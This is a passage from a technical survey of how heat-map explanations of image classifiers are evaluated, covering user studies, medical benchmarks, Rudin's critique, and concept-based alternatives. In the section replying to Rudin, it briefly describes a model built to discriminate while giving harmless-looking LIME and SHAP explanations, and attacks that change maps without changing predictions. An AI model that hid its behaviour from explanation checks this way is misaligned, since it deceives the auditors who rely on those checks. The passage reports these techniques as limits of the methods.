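The differences between bar charts and waterfall plots were not significant, even for the questions about adding up. People did worse with force plots, mainly if they saw them first. A second experiment, with 279 people, used redesigned waterfall and force plots. The redesign brought no clear improvement, although the force plot's disadvantage looked smaller. Collaris and colleagues tentatively recommend bar charts because they are simpler and work as well.

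Some of the questions about direction asked what would happen to the predicted price if a feature increased. Shapley values don't show this, for the reasons Bilodeau and colleagues give in their impossibility theorem, but 91% of people expected a rise or a fall. Collaris and colleagues suspect that they relied on common sense, such as the belief that more crime must lower the price of a house. Even if that is true of houses, it may not be true of the model. Redrawing the chart is unlikely to prevent this mistake, because people can read every bar correctly and still make it.

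### Predicting what the network will do

If people understand a network better after seeing heat maps, they should be able to predict its answers. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 64 people who had technical backgrounds. For each of 14 photographs, participants predicted whether a network would detect a particular animal, which was a cat for half the photographs and a horse for the rest. To help them, they saw 12 similar photographs and the network's answer for each. One group also saw LRP heat maps of the 12 examples, another saw the network's scores, a third saw both and a fourth saw neither.

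People with heat maps were right 60.7% of the time and people without them 55.1%, a difference that only just reached significance (p = 0.045). The network's scores made no significant difference. Heat maps did not make people more confident.

Even the better figure is low. The network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs, correctly in six and wrongly in four, so someone who said "yes" every time would have been right 71% of the time. Participants couldn't have known this, but the comparison shows how little they had learned about the network. They mostly expected the network to be right. Across all groups, they correctly predicted 79% of its correct detections, 47% of its false alarms and 37% of its misses. Heat maps help little with misses, because the map for an animal the network failed to detect usually highlights almost nothing.

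The maps had a much clearer effect on what people noticed. When participants listed the features they thought the network responded to, 84% of the features named by those who saw heat maps were things a map can highlight, such as legs or ears, compared with 55% for those who didn't. People who had not seen the maps more often mentioned the background or the colours. Someone who notices that a network responds to a horse's legs still doesn't know how far its score would fall if the legs were hidden, and they need to know that to predict its answer for a new photograph.

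### Deciding whether the network is right

A more practical task is to decide whether to accept an answer the network has already given. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, gave 320 lay people photographs with the network's label and its confidence in that label, and asked whether the label was correct. Some participants saw nothing else. Others also saw one of these:

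- a Grad-CAM map
- a map from extremal perturbation, which searches for the small part of the photograph that best preserves the class score
- a map from a salient-object detector, a separate program that highlights the most prominent object and knows nothing about the classifier
- the three most similar training photographs of the predicted class.

One experiment used ImageNet, which covers 1,000 everyday classes, and the other used 120 breeds of dog. A third of the photographs had correct labels, a third had wrong ones, and a third had been altered to fool the network.

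| What people saw besides the label | Correct decisions, ImageNet | Correct decisions, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Salient-object detector | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the similar photographs worked significantly better than Grad-CAM, and the three kinds of heat map did not differ significantly. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with extremal perturbation or the similar photographs than with confidence alone. None of the groups did well on dog breeds, since someone who rejected every label would have been right two times out of three.

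Heat maps appear more helpful when the altered photographs are left out and the rest are weighted by how often each kind occurs in practice. On ImageNet, with these adjustments, a simple rule that accepted any label above a fixed confidence was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the confidence were right 84.8% of the time, and people with heat maps were right up to 88.8% of the time. This is among the better evidence that heat maps can help.

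However, people who saw the salient-object detector's maps also beat the simple rule by several points. Those maps contain no information about the classifier, so they can't have helped anyone understand it. They may have helped people find the object and judge for themselves what it was. A heat map from Grad-CAM could help in the same way, and without such a control, researchers would attribute the whole gain to the explanation.

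On the dog breeds, the simple rule was right 81.1% of the time and people were right 76.5% of the time at best. Nguyen and colleagues say that heat maps hurt performance compared with the network alone. But people who saw no heat map also did worse than the rule, so much of the loss came from asking people who don't know dog breeds to overrule a network that can identify them.

### The best-scoring method was not the most useful

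Nguyen and colleagues also checked three common automatic measures, which all score a heat map higher the more it overlaps with a box a person has drawn around the object. These measures correlated poorly with how well people did. Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*. They assigned 166 graduates in information technology to Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME. For each of 12 classes, participants saw three photographs with heat maps. They then estimated how often the network classified that class correctly, and predicted which of six further photographs it would get right.

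The first two rows of the table show how well people did, and the other rows give automatic measures of the same maps. Insertion, the reverse of deletion, adds the highest-scoring pixels to a blurred photograph and measures how quickly the probability of the class rises.

| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
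| Wrong predictions about single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Share of the map inside the object's box | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

Guided backpropagation ranked first on four of the seven automatic measures, including deletion, where it had also done well in Binder and colleagues' test. Yet people estimated the network's accuracy significantly better with Grad-CAM than with either other method. For single photographs, Grad-CAM significantly outperformed only LIME. Before collecting the data, Kares and colleagues had publicly registered their prediction that guided backpropagation would do best.

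The advantage was only two or three percentage points, and no group worked without heat maps, so the experiment can't show that any of the three methods helped. It is also hard to tell which automatic measures predict usefulness. In the LIME group, for example, estimates tended to be worse when the maps had better insertion scores. But each such comparison uses the same 12 classes, so one or two unusual classes could produce the pattern.

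Other results are similarly mixed. According to Kares and colleagues, Colin and colleagues (2022) found that Grad-CAM helped people predict one of three classifiers but not the other two, and that measures of faithfulness did not indicate which maps would be useful. They also cite Morrison and colleagues, who found that Grad-CAM helped people more than LIME did in a game, and Kim and colleagues, who found that people with Grad-CAM maps predicted a network's answers better than chance.

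Heat maps have worked best when a network had one obvious fault. Alqaraawi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Participants first saw ten of its predictions and said whether they trusted it, then saw LIME's explanations of the same predictions. Their trust fell, as it should have. The task was easy because there were only two classes and the classifier relied on a large white area that a map could highlight. The network used with the photographs of cats and horses had many small weaknesses and no single major fault to discover.

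### Liking the picture

Trust is a poor measure of what people have learned, because an explanation can raise trust without teaching them anything. In a study by Lai and Tan, cited by Alqaraawi and colleagues, people tried to spot fake reviews with the help of a classifier. Highlighting words in a review increased people's trust in the classifier's answer even when the words were chosen at random. In Kares and colleagues' experiment, the three groups reported about the same trust and satisfaction, although one group estimated the network's accuracy better than the others.

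Preferences are much easier to collect than predictions. *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, AAAI 2026) introduces PASTA, a set of human ratings and a program that automates such ratings by predicting them. Twenty-four people gave about 633,000 ratings to explanations from 20 methods. They answered six questions, including whether the explanation matched how they would explain the class themselves, whether they could trust it and whether it was easy to understand. On most questions, they preferred heat maps to explanations that list concepts.

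The program, called the PASTA-score, works in three steps:

1. Draw the heat map over the photograph.
2. Pass this picture through a vision-language model, such as CLIP, which turns it into a list of numbers.
3. Give these numbers and the class label to a small network, trained on the human ratings, that predicts a rating, usually from 1 to 5.

Kazmierczak and colleagues tested the program on photographs and explanation methods that were not in its training data. On the question of whether an explanation matched the rater's own, the rank correlation between predicted and actual ratings was about 0.5, while a single human rater reached 0.84 when compared with the most common rating. On the question about ease of understanding, the figures were about 0.2 for the program and 0.72 for the human rater. The program therefore predicts average ratings roughly on the first question and poorly on the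 second.

A larger limitation is that the PASTA-score doesn't take into account the network being explained. If two networks get the same heat map for the same photograph and label, the score must be the same for both, even if the map is right about one network and wrong about the other. The human raters had the same difficulty, since someone looking at a picture of a highlighted dog can judge whether the highlighting makes sense but can't tell whether it is right about the network.

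Kazmierczak and colleagues modified RISE to favour the random masks that people would rate highly, instead of those that best preserved the class probability. In one photograph of a building, the predicted rating rose from 4.13 to 4.32, but a measure of faithfulness fell from 0.098 to 0.033. The map began to highlight some areas for no good reason and to leave out others. In a second example, the rating also rose, but faithfulness hardly changed. Because faithfulness can fall as the rating rises, they warn against using the predicted rating alone.

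They also used the score to pick the best-rated of 13 methods for each photograph, and the chosen maps were slightly more faithful than the average map (0.063 against 0.058). This shows that the maps people prefer need not be less faithful than average, though a user could presumably do better by choosing for faithfulness directly. The score seems most useful for choosing the clearest picture among methods that have already passed tests of faithfulness.

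All these applications use the version of the score trained on the question "is this how I would explain it?" That question invites the same confirmation bias as asking ophthalmologists which picture they prefer. *AttributionLab* (2023) raises this objection to any evaluation based on human intuition. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) also criticises using human annotations as the ground truth, and notes that researchers often promote a new method with examples that fit human understanding.

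### Heat maps and radiologists' markings

Comparisons with human judgement are especially common in medicine, where experts can mark where an image shows disease. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven methods with such markings for ten findings, including an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs and medical devices such as tubes. Two radiologists outlined each finding to provide the reference, and a separate group outlined them again to show how closely experts agree.

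Saporta and colleagues turned each heat map into an outline by keeping only the scores above a threshold, and used two measures to compare the maps with radiologists' outlines. Intersection over union is the area that two outlines share divided by the total area they cover. If a radiologist marks 100 pixels and the map marks 300, including all of those 100, the result is 100/300, or 0.33. The hit rate is more lenient because it requires only that the map's highest-scoring pixel lie inside the radiologist's outline.

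Grad-CAM on a network called DenseNet121 generally did best, but on average its overlap with the reference was about a quarter lower than the second group's, and its hit rate was 29% lower. The gap was widest for lung lesions, which are small. For two findings, atelectasis (a collapsed part of the lung) and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid), the maps overlapped more with the reference than the second group's outlines did. Experts also disagreed with one another, and their overlap was highest for an enlarged heart, at only 0.72.

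Accurate classification did not guarantee a good map. The network had a 97% chance of scoring a random X-ray with a medical device above a random one without, but the map's brightest pixel fell on the device in only about 36% of cases.

Part of the explanation may be Grad-CAM's coarse grid of 14 by 14 numbers. On an X-ray about 2,000 pixels wide, each number covers a square about 143 pixels across. No threshold can recover the outline of a thin tube from such a grid. The maps did worse on findings that were small, elongated or irregular in shape, which fits this explanation.

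But a mismatch can also come from the network. A network might recognise a disease from a hospital's label in the corner of the X-ray, and a correct heat map would then highlight the label instead of the lung. Saporta and colleagues point out that their comparison can't distinguish this case from one in which the network uses the lung but the method fails to show it. The table also includes the cases in which the map matches the radiologist.

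| The network relies on | The method is | The heat map | A doctor who trusts the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| The disease | Right | Matches the radiologist | Rightly accepts the network |
| The label in the corner | Right | Doesn't match | Rightly rejects the network |
| The disease | Wrong | Doesn't match | Rejects a good network |
| The label in the corner | Wrong | May match by luck | Accepts a bad network |

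Saporta and colleagues describe the third row as the nightmare scenario. The fourth row seems at least as dangerous, because a map that highlights the diseased lung gives nobody a reason to look further. This case is also realistic, since Grad-CAM can highlight parts of an image that have no effect on the network's output.

Saporta and colleagues also found that the maps overlapped better with the reference when the network was more confident, and suggest that doctors could use heat maps more safely in those cases. The correlation was weak overall (0.29), and better overlap doesn't show that the network used the marked area. No doctor in the study used a heat map to make a diagnosis. They also warn that a wrong highlight could mislead a doctor or undermine trust in a correct answer. Many large vendors of chest X-ray software already show doctors where the network has supposedly found a disease.

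## What a heat map leaves out and what can replace it

A doctor who reads a heat map perfectly learns where, according to one method, the evidence for a diagnosis lies and how strong it is. Explaining the diagnosis usually takes more information than that, and drawing the map differently can't add it.

### What the colours don't show

A heat map's colours don't show which property of a region mattered. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) discusses a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a kind of woodpecker. The map highlights the bird's head, especially its black eye and a red stripe, but the network could have used their colour, their shape or both. A closer analysis found that the most relevant feature was the dotted texture of the plumage, which few viewers would have guessed from a map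 that highlights the head.

The colours also don't show how features combine, so the OR and AND networks can get identical maps. Without a label, readers can't tell whether a bright patch is evidence for a class compared with a black image or with a rival class.

The colours also don't show how certain the scores are. Suppose that over many runs of LIME, one segment averages 0.30 and another 0.25, and that each score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the variations are independent and normally distributed, a single run puts the two segments in the wrong order about 36% of the time. Methods without randomness can be unstable too. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes attacks that alter a photograph almost invisibly and change its map greatly, while the prediction stays nearly the same. These attacks exploit the jumps in a ReLU network's gradient.

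### A highlighted region is not an outline

Weakly supervised segmentation means training a model to outline objects using images that have labels but no outlines. A common shortcut is to treat a classifier's heat map as a rough outline. Somani and Prasad argue in their 2025 position paper *Rethinking Explainer Trust* that this is unsafe, because a heat map is meant to mark what decided the classification, and that may be only part of the object.

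The paper compares heat maps with object outlines from SAM2, a general-purpose segmentation model. On the Pascal VOC photographs, Grad-CAM's maps covered only 50% to 60% of the object on average. With LIME and SHAP, 30% or more of the highlighted area often lay outside the object. These figures depend on the set-up. The paper also reports an intersection over union of 0.70 between Grad-CAM's maps and the dataset's own outlines, which requires the maps to cover at least 70% of the object. The two results must therefore come from different thresholds or different outlines.

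Heat maps work better as hints for a segmentation model. Somani and Prasad combined several maps and gave SAM2 the high-scoring pixels as examples of the object and the lowest-scoring ones as examples of the background. The resulting outlines scored 78.4% on Pascal VOC, close to the 79.4% of a model trained on full outlines. They attribute this result to SAM2, which corrected and extended the maps.

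### Rudin's case for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that people who make serious decisions, such as whether to grant bail, should use models they can understand instead of explaining ones they can't.

Rudin's best-known example is a photograph of a Siberian husky with two heat maps, one showing the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". The two maps look essentially the same. A heat map can show which part of an image a network uses without showing how the network uses it. Papers tend to show only the map for the correct class, which hides this problem. Rudin adds that because maps often trace edges, they could be identical for every class even if the network was always wrong.

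Any explanation that is simpler than the model, whether or not it is an image, must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the model perfectly, people could use it in place of the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user doesn't know when. Someone may exploit these errors. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites work by Slack and colleagues, who showed that a model can discriminate on real data and still get harmless-looking explanations from LIME and SHAP, because it behaves differently on the unnatural inputs that these methods create.

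Rudin rejects as a myth the usual objection that readable models are less accurate. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information, but a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences was about as accurate on data from one Florida county. Rudin suspects that such cases are common, because many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and a large set of good models probably includes a readable one.

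For photographs, Rudin recommends prototype networks. These compare parts of a new photograph with stored parts of training photographs, such as the throat of a clay-coloured sparrow, and add up the weighted similarities to get each class score. Because the model calculates its scores from these similarities, a list of them can't misrepresent the calculation. The prototype networks that had been trained when Rudin wrote were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on.

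### Replies to Rudin

The argument that explanations must be wrong applies only to methods that imitate a model. These are also the only methods that can be unfaithful in Søgaard's sense. Rudin suggests calling many so-called explanations "summary statistics", which is close to Bordt and colleagues' view.

The husky and flute example is harder to dismiss, because a contrastive map would remove the evidence that the two classes share but wouldn't show what the network does with the rest. Prototype networks have a milder form of the same problem. Someone who learns that a network matched two sparrows by their throats still doesn't know whether it compared colour or texture.

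Readable models are also harder to build. Rudin concedes that they take considerable computation and expert knowledge, and that many organisations have nobody who can build them. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, note the burden on users who already have a network that works well. Achtibat and colleagues add that readable models need special architectures, data or training, so they don't help anyone understand the ordinary networks already in use. Rudin answers that avoiding a flawed model is worth an analyst's time when the stakes are high. This is convincing for bail, where the inputs have names and three rules are enough, but less convincing for photographs, where Rudin's evidence comes from one family of architectures.

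The strongest reply is that heat maps can expose faults. Rudin describes a network for chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", printed on some of the images, and accepts that explaining the black box would have been enough to reveal this. Achtibat and colleagues give a fuller example. An LRP map for a photograph of a safe highlighted a band across the middle, where there was a watermark. They found the filters responsible and switched off the 20 most relevant, one after another. The network could still recognise the safe without them, although the watermark had helped. They then looked for other photographs in which one of the filters mattered, and found similar watermarks in photographs from classes such as "whistle", "mop" and "can opener". The map only showed them where to look, and they tested their suspicion by switching off the filters.

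### Scores for concepts

One alternative to a heat map is to ask about a concept directly. TCAV, the method that Kim and colleagues introduced, measures how a concept such as stripes affects a class such as "zebra":

1. Collect photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs.
2. Run the network on both sets and record the activations in one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The direction at right angles to its boundary, v, represents stripes.
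4. For each photograph of a zebra, compute how fast the zebra score S rises as the activations a move slightly in that direction.
5. Report the share of zebra photographs for which the score rises.

The fourth step uses the formula

sensitivity = ∇S(a) · v

If a layer has two neurons, with a gradient of (2, −1) and a v of (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. If the sensitivity is positive for 80 out of 100 zebra images, the TCAV score is 0.8. A sensitivity of 0.001 counts as much as one of 4, so the TCAV score reflects how often stripes raise the zebra score but not by how much.

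Even a meaningless set of photographs produces a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with different random photographs, typically 500 times, and keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5.

"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" compared TCAV with heat maps on networks trained to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in captioned photographs. Some networks were trained with captions that always matched the picture, and others with captions that were often wrong. Testing the networks without captions showed how much each one relied on the picture. Fifty crowd workers then looked at integrated gradients and SmoothGrad maps and rated how much the picture and the caption had mattered. They judged correctly which had mattered more only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and were about as confident when they were wrong. TCAV scores closely followed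 the networks' real behaviour. The comparison isn't quite even, because people had to interpret only the maps, not the TCAV scores.

TCAV assumes that a concept corresponds to one direction in a layer and that the examples define only that concept. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues show how these assumptions can fail in *Explaining Explainability* (2024). A direction for "striped" may also respond to red. If the stripes in the examples are mostly on the left, the direction may represent "stripes on the left". The choice of comparison photographs can substantially change what the direction represents, and a concept's directions in two layers don't generally have the same effect on the output. Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers and checking how similar the directions for related concepts are.

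### Maps for one concept at a time

TCAV describes a whole class and doesn't show where a concept appears in a photograph. Several newer methods draw a separate map for each concept.

Concept relevance propagation (CRP), from Achtibat and colleagues, is LRP with a filter. In the earlier example, ordinary LRP added the relevances from two hidden neurons and gave the inputs (6, 1). CRP blocks every hidden neuron except the chosen one, so it gives (4, 2) for neuron A and (2, −1) for neuron B. In practice, CRP usually filters by channel.

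A map of one channel is useful only if people know what the channel responds to, so CRP also shows example images. It chooses photographs in which the channel contributed most to a given class, rather than those that activated it most. The difference can matter, as in one network where several channels responded to buttons, but those for round buttons supported "remote control" and counted against "laptop".

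In a user study, people judged whether a black border around a photograph had affected a network's prediction. The study used two networks, one of which had learned to use the border.

| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with example images | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

People rated CRP the least clear of the five methods in the study, although they did best with it. Those who saw integrated gradients did worst and were the most confident. The participants knew in advance that the border was the suspected fault, so the study doesn't show that CRP helps people discover an unknown fault.

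CRP assumes that each channel represents one concept and that people can recognise it from a few examples. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that several channels may share a concept. One channel can also serve several purposes. A channel that detected watermarks also responded to pumas' whiskers and spiders' webs, so example images from a single class would have been misleading.

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, look for concepts that may be spread over many neurons. They take crops from photographs that the network assigns to one class, record the activations in a layer, and split them into a small number of recurring patterns:

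A ≈ U · Wᵀ

Each row of A holds the activations for one crop. W contains the patterns, and U records how much of each pattern each crop contains. No number in U or W can be negative, so patterns can't cancel each other out. In one example, a network labelled an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". An ordinary heat map didn't show why, but CRAFT's maps pointed to two concepts, which looked like dirt and the ski trousers that people wear to clear snow.

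The split may not be unique. The activations (3, 2) could be split into three parts of (1, 0) and two of (0, 1), or into two parts of (1, 1) and one of (1, 0). Both splits are exact, but they give the user different concepts to name.

Fel and colleagues tested how well people could predict a network's answers after studying explanations. A score of 1 means people did no better than without explanations. CRAFT scored 1.53 on a network that confused huskies and wolves because of a bias in its training data, ahead of Grad-CAM's 1.34. On photographs of leaves it scored 1.15, barely ahead of the plain gradient. On two species of fox it scored 0.87, so people did worse with it than without it. Like ordinary heat maps, CRAFT helped most where the network had one obvious fault.

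In CRP and CRAFT, people have to name the concepts. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, ICML 2026) automates this step. A language model lists visual attributes of a class, such as a yellow beak, and a segmentation model looks for them in photographs. ConEx keeps an attribute only if it appears in at least 15% of the class's photographs and overlaps enough with the object. It finds a direction for each attribute, much as TCAV does, and combines the attribute's locations with LRP scores. It then weights each attribute by the relative fall in probability when the matching region is blacked out. For example, a fall from 0.8 to 0.6 gives a weight of 0.25.

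ConEx did slightly better than the other methods on insertion and deletion tests. In a study, 58 people matched a highlighted concept to its explanation 72% of the time, compared with 58% for an older automatic method. The study shows that people can recognise the concepts, but it doesn't test whether the network uses them.

ConEx seems a poor choice for finding shortcuts, however. A watermark in the corner doesn't overlap with the object, so the overlap rule would probably discard it, and a language model's description of huskies may not include snow. ConEx also can't yet produce maps for single photographs when the network is a vision transformer.

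### Written descriptions and graphs

A model can also describe in words what a unit responds to. Researchers usually show it the photographs that activate the unit most and ask what they have in common. This method also assumes that the description fits the unit and not just those photographs. A second model can test this by predicting the unit's activations on other images from the description alone. For example, "responds to any white pixel" fits the brightest image, (1, 1), for both two-pixel networks. But it predicts a strong response to (1, 0), which is correct only for the OR network.

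A written explanation of a single prediction needs a different check, because a model can write a sensible sentence about ears and fur from a photograph of a husky and the label "husky", without any information from the classifier. Researchers can compare that sentence with the one the model writes when they also give it the classifier's activations.

Attribution graphs try to show how features combine. Anthropic published such graphs for its language models in 2025. The researchers replaced parts of the model with a substitute that is easier to interpret, in which most features are inactive at any moment. They then calculated how strongly each active feature contributes to later ones. For a prompt about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph led from "Dallas" to "Texas" and then to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model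 answered "Sacramento".

Using a graph to explain the original model assumes that the stand-in reaches its answer the same way, so experiments on the original, such as swapping states, are essential. The method also doesn't explain the model's attention, which determines how information moves between words, because it holds attention fixed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* treats such work as answering a separate question, what the model computes, and doesn't compare it with heat maps.

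### Publishing the scores and the assumptions

Every alternative replaces some of a heat map's assumptions with others, so whoever publishes an explanation should state its assumptions and include the numbers behind any picture. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a ten-item checklist for attributions. The table shows the checklist filled in for an invented heat map of a Northern Flicker, made with integrated gradients.

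| Item | Entry for the invented map |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | A ResNet-50 trained on 200 bird species. The map explains the class score for "Northern Flicker", which is 12.4 for this photograph. |
| 2. Features and display | Single pixels, with the three colour scores added. Red is positive, blue negative and white zero. Clipped at the 99th percentile of absolute values, with no blur. |
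| 3. Baseline | A plain image in the average colour of the training photographs, with a score of 0.9. |
| 4. Meaning of "absent" | A pixel is absent when it has the baseline colour. |
| 5. Path or sampling | A straight line from the baseline to the photograph, in 100 steps. |
| 6. Axioms | The exact attributions satisfy completeness, sensitivity and implementation invariance. The clipped picture doesn't preserve the total. |
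| 7. Approximation and randomness | The attributions add up to 11.4 instead of 11.5, an error of 0.9%. The method uses no random numbers. |
| 8. Sanity check | With every weight randomised, the new map has a rank correlation of 0.03 with the original, signs included. |
| 9. Faithfulness and stability | Deleting the top tenth of the pixels lowers the score to 5.1, while deleting a random tenth lowers it to 10.8. Maps of slightly noisy copies have an average rank correlation of 0.81 with the original. |
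| 10. Known failures | Brown plumage close to the baseline colour may score too low. Images along the path look unnatural. |

The items work best together. For example, a heat map of fresh noise would pass the sanity check in item 8 but fail the stability test in item 9. On item 3, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* says that a baseline of zeros is almost always wrong for images and recommends a blurred or average image instead.

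The checklist can also help when two methods disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* advises checking first that both explain the same output for the same kind of feature, then comparing their baselines and their definitions of an "absent" feature, and then measuring the approximation error. A difference counts as a real disagreement only if it remains after these checks.

The ten items do not include the raw scores, which should be published in a separate file. A reader could then compare the total score for the flicker's head with the total for its plumage.
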